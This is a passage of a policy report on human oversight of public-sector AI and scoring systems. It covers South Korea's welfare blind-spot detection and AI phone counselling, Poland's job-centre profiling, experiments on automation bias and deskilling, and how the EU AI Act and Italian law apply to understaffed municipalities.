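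People who already receive a benefit can be in danger too. In 2019 a mother and her young son, who had epilepsy, died in the Bongcheon area of Seoul. She was receiving a childcare allowance and had visited the neighbourhood office a couple of times, for example to change her bank details. She had also met the managers of her rented flat about unpaid charges. 함영진 and colleagues doubt that the allowance was the only benefit open to a newly divorced parent. Officials regularly check recipients' income, mainly to find people receiving too much, and the researchers propose that they also use these checks to find benefits people are missing.

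In November 2026 the government announced a welfare plan for 2027 to 2029 that widens eligibility for the living allowance and creates a quick payment of 300,000 won (a little over 200 US dollars) for households in crisis, according to 소 (2026), in *생계급여 기준 35%로 확대·위기가구엔 30만원 지원… 4차 기초생활보장 종합계획 발표*. The payment is small, but being able to offer money quickly gives officials a better reason to visit these households.

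### The deaths in Suwon

In August 2022 a mother in her sixties and two daughters in their forties took their own lives in Suwon, a city south of Seoul. The family had been struggling with illness and debt. They had no income and lived in a one-room flat that cost 420,000 won a month, according to the newspaper editorial *Reexamine the welfare information system* (2022). They had never applied for help from the local government or a welfare agency.

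The system had picked up part of the family's trouble. They were 16 months behind on their health insurance, and this information reached the neighbouring city of Hwaseong, where they were still registered because they had not reported their move to Suwon. An official from Hwaseong went to the old address, learned that the family did not live there and could not trace them. Officials in Suwon could have reached them but had no record that they lived in the city.

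The official at that address needed a current address or a working phone number, and the authority to keep searching across a city boundary. A more accurate ranking or a colleague to double-check the case would not have helped.

A similar failure came to light in Seoul that October, after a woman had died alone in her rented flat. The ministry had flagged her five times since May 2021 over unpaid phone and health insurance bills. The local official could not find her contact details and never managed to see her. A simple rule could have sent her case to someone with more power to trace people after the second flag. Mie's child protection software had a comparable gap, since it raised no alarm when staff lost contact with a child.

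### More data after Suwon

The government responded in November 2022 with a plan to add more types of record to the system and give officials better access to phone numbers and full addresses. Better access to these contact details deals directly with what went wrong in Suwon. The government has also kept adding types of record. The system used 45 by August 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Gwanak-gu Introduces Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Identify Welfare Blind Spots* (2024), and now uses 47.

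The ministry plans to add records of victims of illegal lending, people whose debt repayment plans have collapsed and households with abnormal water use (신 (2026), *복지부, 위기가구 발굴 확대…'불법사금융 피해자·취약채무자' 구제*). In June 2026 it also decided to collect data such as electricity and water records every month instead of every two months (신 (2026), *복지부, 위기정보 입수주기 2개월→매월로 단축*). More recent data should give officials a better chance of reaching a household before it moves or falls further into debt. But the new types of record will also add names to officials' lists, and unless the ministry removes others, each official will have less time for each person.

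Even a large set of records misses many people. In April and May 2024 the ministry tested an app that lets people report a crisis in their own household or a neighbour's. Of the 189 people reported, 170 had never appeared on the system's lists, according to Asia Business Daily's *"If You Are Near an Isolated Youth, Try Requesting Help with 'This App'"* (2024). This suggests that the AI misses people often enough for the misses to be worth measuring. It does not show that the AI misses nine in ten people in need, because the sample is small and people may report neighbours whose problems leave no trace in billing records. Offices could visit a random sample of the people in the records whom the model did not select, as a water utility could search a sample of its unmarked zones.

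Some of these gaps will remain however many records the ministry adds. 이주미 (2026) points out in *탈신청주의를 위한 데이터 측면에서의 검토 사항* that administrative data cannot fully capture a crisis as it happens, or money that relatives give each other.

The ministry has also returned to home visits. By April 2026 about 3,000 flagged people still had unresolved cases, for instance because officials could not find them. In June the ministry told local governments to visit them all that month, according to 이데일리's *복지부, 폭염·호우 취약계층 보호 총력…소재 불명 위기가구 3000명 전수조사* (2026). This is fewer than one person per neighbourhood office, so a thorough search is feasible. The search would help most if officials also rechecked cases that a colleague had closed after going to the wrong address.

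### Telephone interviews by AI

Making first contact used to take officials a lot of time, and since 2024 the ministry has used AI to make some of the first calls. Gangdong, a district of Seoul, joined the ministry's pilot in April 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Gangdong-gu, Identifying Vulnerable Households Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

The system first texts the person that a call is coming. According to Asia Business Daily's *Smart Welfare Counseling... Yeongdeungpo-gu Uses Artificial Intelligence to Identify At-Risk Households* (2024), the call then appears on their phone as AI welfare counselling from their own neighbourhood, so that they are more likely to pick up. The AI asks everyone standard questions about health, money and work, then others that depend on their answers and on the records that led to the flag. If a household needs help urgently, the system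 gives the household the contact details of the official in charge. The system also lets officials spend more time on in-depth counselling.

Fewer people answer these calls than ordinary ones, according to 비즈한국's *AI Welfare and Care Innovation Task Force Launches* (2025). The agency that runs the system has tried to raise the answer rate with the text messages and with apps that identify callers. Some people who do answer may be uncomfortable discussing illness or debt with a machine. Private companies' AI counsellors have handled more calls, but often scored poorly on customer satisfaction.

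Answer rates and satisfaction scores do not show whether the AI recognises people in trouble. To find out, officials would have to call or visit a random sample of the people who told the AI they were fine. A proud or frightened person might tell an official the same thing, but an official who visits can also see an empty fridge or a pile of unopened letters.

How much time the calls save depends mostly on what the office does about people who don't answer. Suppose an office receives 54 names and each first contact takes an official 15 minutes, so contacting everyone would take 13.5 hours. The AI calls all 54 people instead. Thirty-two answer, 16 of whom report a problem, and 22 don't answer.

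| What the office does after the AI calls (invented figures) | People an official contacts | Hours needed | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts those with problems and those who did not answer | 38 | 9.5 | 4 |
| Contacts only those who reported a problem | 16 | 4 | 9.5 |

The second approach saves more than twice as much time as the first, but it drops the people who are hardest to reach. The family in Suwon would probably have been among them. The first approach adds some oversight capacity, because officials spend less time on people who are managing. Under the second, someone who doesn't answer the phone gets no help, even though no official has made that decision and nobody checks it.

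Giving people in urgent need a phone number carries a similar risk, because someone who has never asked for help may not call. The system should alert the official as well.

Nam Chan-seop, a professor of social welfare at Dong-A University, told 비즈한국 that finding people with AI and paying them is not enough, because people on welfare often lack social ties and need a person who can become their lifeline. At a memorial for the family in Songpa in February 2026, anti-poverty groups demanded changes to the benefit rules instead of AI, and criticised searches that do not lead to support (기초생활보장법바로세우기공동행동 and other groups (2026), *송파 세 모녀 12주기 추모제*). Better rules would give officials more to offer the people they find, but would not help them find a family that has moved without registering.

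The Seoul district of Gwanak has added human review instead. In a pilot from June to December 2026, the head of each neighbourhood welfare team rechecks the results of first consultations for warning signs that a colleague missed, according to Herald Business. The review adds experience that a newer official may lack. It also takes more staff time, in a district where the search for people in need has already sharply increased consultations. Team leaders could limit the extra work by concentrating on cases that a colleague wants to close without support.

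### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems in listed fields that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. One of these fields is decision-making by public bodies that affects citizens, such as checking eligibility for public services.

Organisations that develop high-impact AI or provide services with it must manage its risks, protect users and keep records of what they have done. They must be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically possible. They must also have people manage and supervise the system. The Act itself sets no minimum number of supervisors or cases to check, so an organisation could formally comply while having very little capacity for oversight.

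It is unclear whether these duties apply to the blind spot system. The AI selects people for a visit, and an official then decides whether they qualify for help, so the ministry could argue that the AI makes no decision about eligibility. But being on the list can determine whether someone who would never apply gets any help. The Act also distinguishes between organisations that provide AI services and those that use them, and a ministry that runs a model for its own staff does not clearly belong to either group. The telephone interviews look more like a service to the public, but they do not decide on benefits either.

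The law would apply more clearly if South Korea began paying benefits automatically. In the second half of 2025, the president's remarks started a debate about whether people should still have to apply. 한국보건사회연구원's *신청주의 논쟁의 해석과 정책적 시사점* (2026) reviews that debate. 이주미 recommends starting with simple universal payments such as child allowance, and automating means-tested benefits only after simplifying their rules. Automatic payments would help people who never apply and would spare officials many visits. But if the data were wrong, officials might not make a visit where they could notice the error.

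In August 2026 the government announced plans for ethical standards and impact assessments specific to public-sector AI, along with basic AI training for all officials, according to *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입* (박, 2026). An impact assessment of the blind spot system could require the ministry to publish how many people the system flags per official, how many of those people officials reach, and the results of checks on a random sample of unflagged households.

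## Job centres in Poland and experiments on human checking

South Korean welfare officials visit a household and then decide for themselves what help it needs. In Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019, a computer first put each unemployed person into one of three categories, which largely determined the help on offer. Clerks could then change the category but hardly ever did.

The Polish software was a simple scoring formula without any machine learning. But its users, like officials who review an AI's output, had to decide whether to accept a computer's recommendation.

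### How Poland sorted the unemployed

When the labour ministry began work on the system in 2012, Poland had more than two million registered unemployed people and an unemployment rate of 13.4 per cent. The year before, fewer than 13 per cent of the unemployed received help such as training or a subsidised job. Under the old rules, about 90 per cent of the unemployed belonged to a priority group, so job centres largely chose for themselves who got the few places. The ministry wanted more control over that choice.

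Under the new system, a clerk interviewed each person and filled in a questionnaire with 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age, sex and education, came from the registration record. The clerk chose the other 16 from fixed lists. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, and a high total meant low "employability".

Many of the points depended on attitudes. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, people who had registered mainly to get health insurance received 4 points, and another 4 if they would not have registered had they been insured another way. Those who thought they had no chance of finding work, and that the job centre should find it for them, received 7. These three answers add up to 15 points, and anyone with more than 22 fell outside the top category. Being a woman also added one point.

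| Category | Points (out of 155) | Help available | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Up to 22 | Mainly job placement, with training or a business grant only in justified cases | 2% |
| Second | More than 22, up to 59 | The widest range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs | 65% |
| Third | More than 59 | None of the regular programmes, only outsourced services and special schemes that were rarely available | 33% |

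The shares come from an article published by HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. They differ from the ministry's plans. Ministry staff had adjusted the formula on pilot data, aiming to put 20 per cent of people in the first category, 60 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. In 2015 they quietly changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent.

The designers, most of them civil servants, did not analyse what unemployed people needed or estimate their chances of finding work. The law called for help "appropriate" to a person's needs, but the formula reflected how the ministry wanted to divide its money. This made the result hard to check, because a clerk who doubted a score of 60 had no correct answer to compare it with.

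The third category mattered most, because it shut perhaps 300,000 to 400,000 people a year out of most programmes. But people in it kept their free health insurance without having to look for work, so a clerk might leave someone there as a kindness.

### Why clerks seldom changed the result

In 2015, Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz reported that clerks changed the computer's category for 0.58 per cent of people, or about six in every 1,000. They wrote the report, *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Later research puts the share below 4 per cent.

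Chance alone would not produce this much agreement. If clerks had assigned people at random in the same proportions as the software, they would have matched it only about 53 per cent of the time (0.02² + 0.65² + 0.33²). Clerks may often have agreed because they thought the category was right, but they also told researchers that they lacked time to consider the details, feared trouble with their supervisors, or believed that the computer was objective.

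Accepting the category was also less work, because a clerk who disagreed had to write a justification. Disagreeing might not help the client either, since moving someone into the second category let them apply for a training place but did not create one.

The override rate doesn't capture all of the clerks' influence, because they sometimes chose answers during the interview that would produce the category they wanted. The records would count these cases as agreement with the computer, and the answers would be less reliable. A manager who monitored only overrides would therefore underestimate how often clerks disagreed.

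Poland's job centres had too many clients for their staff, partly because people who did not want a job could register as unemployed to get free health insurance. The overload did not come from a loss of staff, so Poland's experience is no evidence about what happens when officials retire and nobody replaces them. The effect on a single review could still be much the same, because the time available depends on the number of cases per official.

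Registered unemployment had fallen below one million by the end of 2019, which should have eased the pressure on job centres, but their staffing still depends on tight budgets. According to the OECD, local authorities in Poland rarely put their own money into job centre staff, and a 2025 reform extended the centres' services to people who are not looking for work.

Giving clerks more time would probably not have been enough. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research focused on the mental limits of the people doing the checking and neglected their circumstances. She sorts the influences on Polish clerks into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Hiring more clerks would not have changed, for example, the shortage of training places, which was a matter of policy, or the requirement for a written justification, which was built into the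 technology.

### How the system ended

The ministry kept the scoring secret, arguing that unemployed people would otherwise manipulate it. An online newspaper published a leaked copy of the questionnaire in 2014, and in 2016 the Panoptykon Foundation won a court case that forced the ministry to release the formula. People could not appeal against their category, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

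In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system on procedural grounds, because the constitution required an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation, to list the personal data that job centres would use. The government could have fixed this by moving the list into the act. But the Supreme Audit Office also found that excluding the third category from programmes was discriminatory, and the government abolished profiling in 2019.

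Journalists, campaigners, judges and auditors thus found faults that five years of case review had not corrected. They had the authority to question the rules and, after 2016, could read the formula, whereas a clerk could only change one person's category at a time.

### Professionals who largely ignored the advice

Polish clerks almost always accepted the computer's recommendation, but in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals paid very little attention to an AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results, and a shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes how the researchers built the AI.

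The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 tokens, which grew to 300, and decided how many to pay back.

In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between these applicants. Each saw 12 pairs and was shown every applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The human resources staff tried to hire people who were good at sums, and the bankers tried to lend to people who would repay a lot. Both groups earned more if they chose well.

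About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Biased AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
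| Sums if the professional had always followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Tokens repaid by the borrower | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Tokens if the professional had always followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, five points above chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the biased one. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

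The professionals probably lost less by ignoring the AI than the table suggests. The researchers trained the AI on the same 528 people and did not test it on new ones, so its recommendations may look better than they would for other people.

Even weak influence from the AI changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the biased AI it became a preference for men, mainly among male professionals. The biased AI also made everyone less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not help Italians much, because German professionals still preferred Germans.

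The professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than the others. Despite the warning, those with the biased AI rated it as fair as the others rated theirs. An office may therefore learn very little by asking its reviewers whether a system is fair or whether they think for themselves.

The experiment has an important weakness as a test of oversight, because without AI the professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random. Experience in a bank apparently helps little in predicting how strangers will behave in a game with tokens, so the participants had no real skill for checking the AI. An experienced caseworker who knows the family might do much better than these participants, though a new caseworker might not.

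The setting could also explain why the professionals behaved so differently from Polish clerks. The professionals had to pick one of two people each time, so they had no ready-made decision to accept. They also had no queue of clients, no supervisor to fear and no justification to write. The contrast suggests that how often people follow a machine depends heavily on how the office arranges the choice, although no experiment has compared the two arrangements directly.

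### Advice that fits what people already think

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested automation bias more directly in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

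In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to stick to the prediction when it came from the algorithm than when it came from a person. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from a machine or a person.

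The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They too showed no special deference to the algorithm, and the effect of ethnic background did not appear. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

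These results compare how people respond to machine advice and human advice. People may defer too much to both, so the results do not show that officials check machine advice well. The warning that EU law now envisages for overseers is about machines in particular. It could therefore miss part of the problem, because an official who accepts whatever a senior colleague writes in the file will need the same help.

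In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations made no difference to their trust.

This kind of checking works when the official is right and the machine is wrong. If both make the same mistake, the machine's agreement will make the official more certain of it. This may have happened to the head of the child guidance centre in Tsu, to whom a protection rate of 39 per cent felt about right.

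### Biased advice that almost nobody noticed

In more recent hiring experiments, people followed AI more readily than the bankers and human resources staff had. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked 294 people to act as hiring managers and make 60 decisions. Participants chose first without AI, then with an AI that favoured either men or women, and then without it again. When the candidates were about equally qualified, participants followed the AI 70 per cent of the time. Only eight participants noticed that it was biased.

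Even an attentive person would find it difficult to spot such a bias from a few cases. Suppose an AI recommends the man in 60 per cent of pairs in which a man and a woman are equally good. A reviewer who sees 12 of these pairs can expect about seven recommendations for men, against six from an unbiased system. In a log of 600 pairs, the expected figures would be 360 and 300, a gap that chance alone would almost never produce. An office should therefore look for bias through system monitoring, even if its reviewers are careful.

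The experiment's last phase is more worrying for anyone who plans to keep officials in practice by having them work without AI. After using the biased AI, participants continued to favour the sex it had favoured when they worked without it. Those who had also seen explanations of what would have changed the AI's recommendation favoured the other sex instead. Kuhl and Bush found that explanations can have a lasting effect, but not that they make people neutral.

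University of Washington researchers had participants choose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and details such as names indicated their race. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants' choices reflected the bias in the AI's suggestions. Having participants first take a test of their unconscious associations is inexpensive, but it reduced the bias by only 13 per cent.

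Neither experiment used civil servants, and the participants had no responsibility for real applicants. The Dutch studies included officials, but gave them predictions and recommendations. Checking a page that a language model has drafted or summarised is a different task, so the 55 and 70 per cent figures may not apply to it.

### What happened to Polish endoscopists

Even a good reviewer may get worse once a machine takes over the work that kept them in practice. A study of Polish endoscopists tried to measure this deskilling. These doctors use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen as they work.

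In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that began using such AI in late 2021. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced.

Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when they worked without it again, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). The fall was six percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the two groups of patients were comparable, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors would have found before but now missed.

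The study cannot show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of similar doctors working without AI over the same months. Something else that changed at the time could have caused it. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients can differ in other ways.

Two of the study's figures suggest that something else did change. When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in about 25 per cent of patients. That is also lower than the rate before the AI was introduced, although trials have generally found that such AI raises detection. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, and the busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

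It is still reasonable to suspect deskilling. A doctor who gets used to a box appearing around each growth might search the rest of the screen less thoroughly. Researchers could test this properly by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then having all of them work unaided.

The study did not test whether the result applies to office work. Endoscopists search a moving image, and may quickly lose the habit of attention this requires. A caseworker who assesses a family reads files, asks questions and talks to colleagues, and may keep these skills longer. But an endoscopist performs the examination several times a week, while an official who reviews AI summaries may seldom write one.

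### Conditions for better checking

There is only weak evidence that busy clerks would check better if they had more time. It consists mainly of what Polish clerks said about their work, and none of these experiments gave some reviewers more time than others. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment said they cared more about being correct than being fast, but they still did no better than chance. Reviewers seem to need time for a proper check, but more time helps only if they have a useful way to spend it.

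Independent information gives human checkers a basis for questioning an algorithm's answer. In the Dutch experiments, participants who could see contrary evidence did not favour the algorithm over a human expert. This is moderate evidence at best, because the researchers did not compare them with people who lacked that information. A stronger argument is that nobody can recognise a wrong answer without some knowledge that did not come from the machine.

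A job centre could have applied this by asking clerks to record the category they would choose before the software displayed its own. This would have taken perhaps a minute, since the clerks had just interviewed the person. Managers would have learned how often clerks really disagreed with the software, and could have sent those cases to a second person. The second person is important because the police study and the Joint Research Centre's experiment both suggest that officials left to themselves will partly follow their own preferences.

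After their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed only 13 professionals, who asked for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well and for guidance on when to overrule the AI. The researchers did not test whether either measure would work. Feedback is also slow and one-sided in many public services. A job centre can find out whether someone found work after a training course, but not whether a person it turned away would have found work after taking the same course.

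An office can get quicker feedback by mixing a few cases with known errors into the reviewers' work and telling them afterwards which errors they missed. This would also measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. The planted errors should resemble real mistakes, because very obvious ones would make the reviewers look better than they are. The test cases should never reach a resident's file, and checking them would take up some of the reviewers' time.

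The case for regular practice without AI rests on the endoscopy study, which suggests that skills may fade but did not test whether practice would prevent this. Practice is still a sensible precaution where officials must be able to keep working when the system fails, or where a mistake could kill someone. However, in Kuhl and Bush's hiring experiment, people who had used a biased AI carried its preferences into their later unaided decisions. An office that wants to know how its staff judge cases by themselves should therefore record a sample of their decisions before it starts using the AI.

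## The European Union's oversight duty and Italy's municipalities

Polish clerks had the power to overrule the computer but little time or support for doing so. Under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, public bodies will have to give the people who oversee "high-risk" AI the competence, training, authority and support they need. Italy's municipalities will find this hard because they have lost more than a quarter of their staff since 2007, and about 5,500 of the 7,900 have no more than 5,000 residents.

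### What the Act requires of a public body

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A town that buys a system is a deployer, so it depends on the provider for some of the oversight and must organise the rest itself.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They need to be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias. The provider builds some oversight measures into the product and leaves others for the deployer to carry out.

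The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. Besides choosing suitable overseers, a deployer must monitor the system's operation and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell people when it uses high-risk AI to make or help make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the supervising authority. Public bodies must also register their use in an EU database and may not use a system that is missing from it.

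Article 26 covers both case review and system monitoring, but it does not specify how many hours or checks are required, or which qualifications. It mentions skill and authority but not time, although "support" could include time. Deployers are free to organise their own staff, which helps small towns but makes it hard to tell when a town has done too little.

Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected and what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how residents can complain. It then reports the results to the supervising authority. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

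### Which municipal uses count as high-risk

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. The list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The Act's preamble includes social and housing assistance among its examples.

| Municipal use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Deciding who gets, keeps or must repay a social benefit | Yes |
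| Ranking candidates for a municipal job | Yes |
| Allocating school places | Yes |
| Protecting the water supply, for example by monitoring pressure | Yes, if it is a safety component |
| Finding leaks for a repair crew to check | Probably not, unless safety depends on it |
| Scoring the danger to a child | Unclear, because the list does not mention child protection |
| Transcribing meetings, translating or drafting routine letters | No |
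| Answering residents' questions about opening hours | No, but residents must know that they are talking to a machine |

A system for a listed use is exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. A system that sorts incoming forms by type might qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so most software that scores claimants is not exempt.

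The Polish job centre formula would probably fall outside the Act, which does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A town could therefore do much the same harm with a points table as with a trained model, yet have none of these duties. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification at about the time the Act was amended, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and these may make the boundaries clearer.

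### A later deadline and a weaker training duty

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For stand-alone systems, which include software that assesses benefit claims, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards and other support were ready, but the final text has fixed dates.

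The amendment did not change the wording on overseers. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended Act, still includes the requirement that overseers have competence, training, authority and support.

The duty on AI literacy did change. Since February 2025, organisations that provide or use any AI, whether high-risk or not, have had to do their best to ensure that their staff understand it well enough. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the revised duty as an obligation of means, so a town must make a suitable effort but need not guarantee that its staff reach a given level. Lawmakers chose this over a purely voluntary approach. A short general course might satisfy the revised duty, but it would not make a clerk competent to oversee a high-risk system, as Article 26 separately requires.

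### Italy's municipal workforce

Italian municipalities employed 479,233 people in 2007 and 341,659 in 2023, according to IFEL's *Il personale dei Comuni italiani* (2025), which is based on state accounts. That is a fall from 8.0 to 5.8 employees per 1,000 residents. IFEL is the research foundation of the municipalities' association, ANCI, so it has an interest in showing a shortage. But the national statistics office, Istat, found a similar trend. Its *Focus Amministrazioni comunali* (2024) estimates that municipalities lost about 80,000 staff, or 20 per cent, between 2011 and 2021, with the south losing more than the rest of the country.

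In Italy, unlike in Japan, the total headcount supports the claim that officials have become scarce. The general administration workforce of Japan's municipalities shrank by 16 per cent in 31 years, while Italy's municipal workforce shrank by 29 per cent in 16 years.

The main cause was the limits Italian governments put on hiring for years to save money, rather than an ageing population. At one point, the government barred municipalities from recruiting so that they would take on surplus staff from the provinces, the level above them. With few young recruits, the average age of permanent employees rose from 47 in 2007 to 51 in 2023. The share of municipal staff over 60 rose from 7 to 21 per cent in ten years, according to Istat.

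The decline has stopped. Staff numbers rose by about 1,500 in 2024, to 343,200, according to IFEL's *Rapporto sul personale dei Comuni italiani* (2026). But IFEL expects about 10,500 people a year to retire over the next seven years, and another 10,200 a year to leave for other reasons. That adds up to 145,000 departures, or 46 per cent of the permanent staff.

That forecast covers only departures, and municipalities can replace the people who leave. In 2024 they hired 28,020 people, well above the 20,700 departures that IFEL expects each year. If they replaced everyone who left, the headcount would hold steady, but nearly half of the permanent staff would have joined within the past seven years. Italy would then have enough reviewers but too few experienced ones, a problem like that of Japan's child guidance centres.

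Low pay makes experienced staff harder to keep. Mid-level municipal employees earn an average of 29,993 euros a year, compared with 33,267 in the regional governments. In 2023, 70 per cent of municipalities with 1,001 to 5,000 residents also had no staff training plan, and municipalities as a whole spent 92 euros per employee on training.

### The missing secretaries

Italian law requires every municipality to have a secretary, a senior official who advises on whether its decisions are lawful and usually coordinates its staff. In a small town, the secretary may be the only official with legal training, and so the obvious person to handle an impact assessment or a contract for AI.

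About half of Italy's municipal secretary posts, some of them shared between towns, had no permanent holder in October 2025 (2,495 of 4,924), according to the Dipartimento della Funzione Pubblica's *DPCM 8 gennaio 2026* (2026), a government decree on recruitment. Of the vacant posts, 1,561 were in places with fewer than 3,000 residents. ANCI Digitale's *Laboratorio Persone* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of posts in small municipalities lack a secretary. A secretary from elsewhere can cover a vacant post for a few hours a week, but those hours are already needed for budgets, contracts and council meetings.

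Recruitment has been slow. The interior ministry may hire 120 per cent of the number of secretaries who left the year before. Since 82 left in 2024, it could hire 98, a net gain of 16, while the total shortage is 2,263. Authorisations left over from earlier years allow a larger intake for now, and the latest training course had 441 places. Even if all the trainees went to vacant posts, they would fill fewer than one in five. In summer 2026 the government also offered municipalities with up to 5,000 residents a contribution towards the cost of a secretary, according to the Dipartimento della Funzione Pubblica's *Parliamo Funzione Pubblica* (2026). This will help towns that could not afford a secretary, but it does not increase the number of trained secretaries.

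### Who answers for a decision under Law 132

Italy also has its own AI law, Law 132 of September 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), which the public-sector union Cisl Fp (2026) describes as the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU. It requires human oversight and the possibility of human intervention. Under Article 3, it creates no new duties for AI systems beyond those in the EU Act.

Article 14 of the Italian law allows public bodies to use AI to work faster and improve their services, provided that people can find out how the AI works and the body can trace its use. AI may only support an official's decision. The official keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for the result.

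These rules already apply to all AI, including a chatbot that drafts refusal letters. They benefit residents, who can hold a named official to account instead of arguing with a software company. But being responsible for a recommendation does not help an official understand it. If she cannot see why the system recommended refusing a claim, she must either redo the whole assessment or sign a decision she cannot defend.

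Public bodies also have to take technical, organisational and training measures, but Article 14 gives them no extra money or staff to do so. The opposition Democratic Party criticised this while the bill was in parliament. Its members (Deputati PD) pointed out that almost a third of municipalities in the south were insolvent or close to it, and argued that these municipalities could not bring in AI without investment.

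### A town of 2,000 people

A hypothetical town of 2,000 people has ten employees, slightly fewer than IFEL's average for towns of its size. Two work outdoors, one drives the school bus and one is a police officer. The others are an accountant, a surveyor, a registry clerk, two general clerks and a social worker. A secretary from another town comes one day a week. The town receives 150 claims a year for help with rent, heating and school meals, and it buys a system that recommends whether to approve each one.

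| Duty | Who could perform it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system for oversight | The provider | Nobody in the town can test the design |
| Review recommendations and overrule them | The social worker | She needs training, a deputy and the authority to decide |
| Make sure the data entered are suitable | A general clerk | Little, if the form is clear |
| Monitor performance and report risks | Nobody alone | There are too few cases and no data skills |
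| Suspend the system | The head of the office | Someone first has to notice the problem |
| Keep the logs | The provider, under the contract | The town must be able to get and read them |
| Register the use and tell claimants about it | A general clerk | Little |
| Assess the effects on fundamental rights | The visiting secretary, with the social worker | It competes with everything else on the secretary's one day |

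The social worker has enough time for case review. At 15 minutes a claim, she can check all 150 in less than 38 hours a year. She also knows the work, and probably many of the families. In this respect the town is better placed than a large city, which could check only a sample.

The social worker's authority is less certain. In towns with fewer than 5,000 residents, Italian law allows a member of the town's political executive to run an office and sign its decisions, so the person who can overrule the AI may be a councillor who has never assessed a claim. The town would need a written rule that the social worker's view prevails over the AI's recommendation, or at least that nobody can override her without giving reasons.

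Monitoring is the hardest duty to perform. If the system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, it makes three mistakes a year, too few to show whether an update has made it worse.

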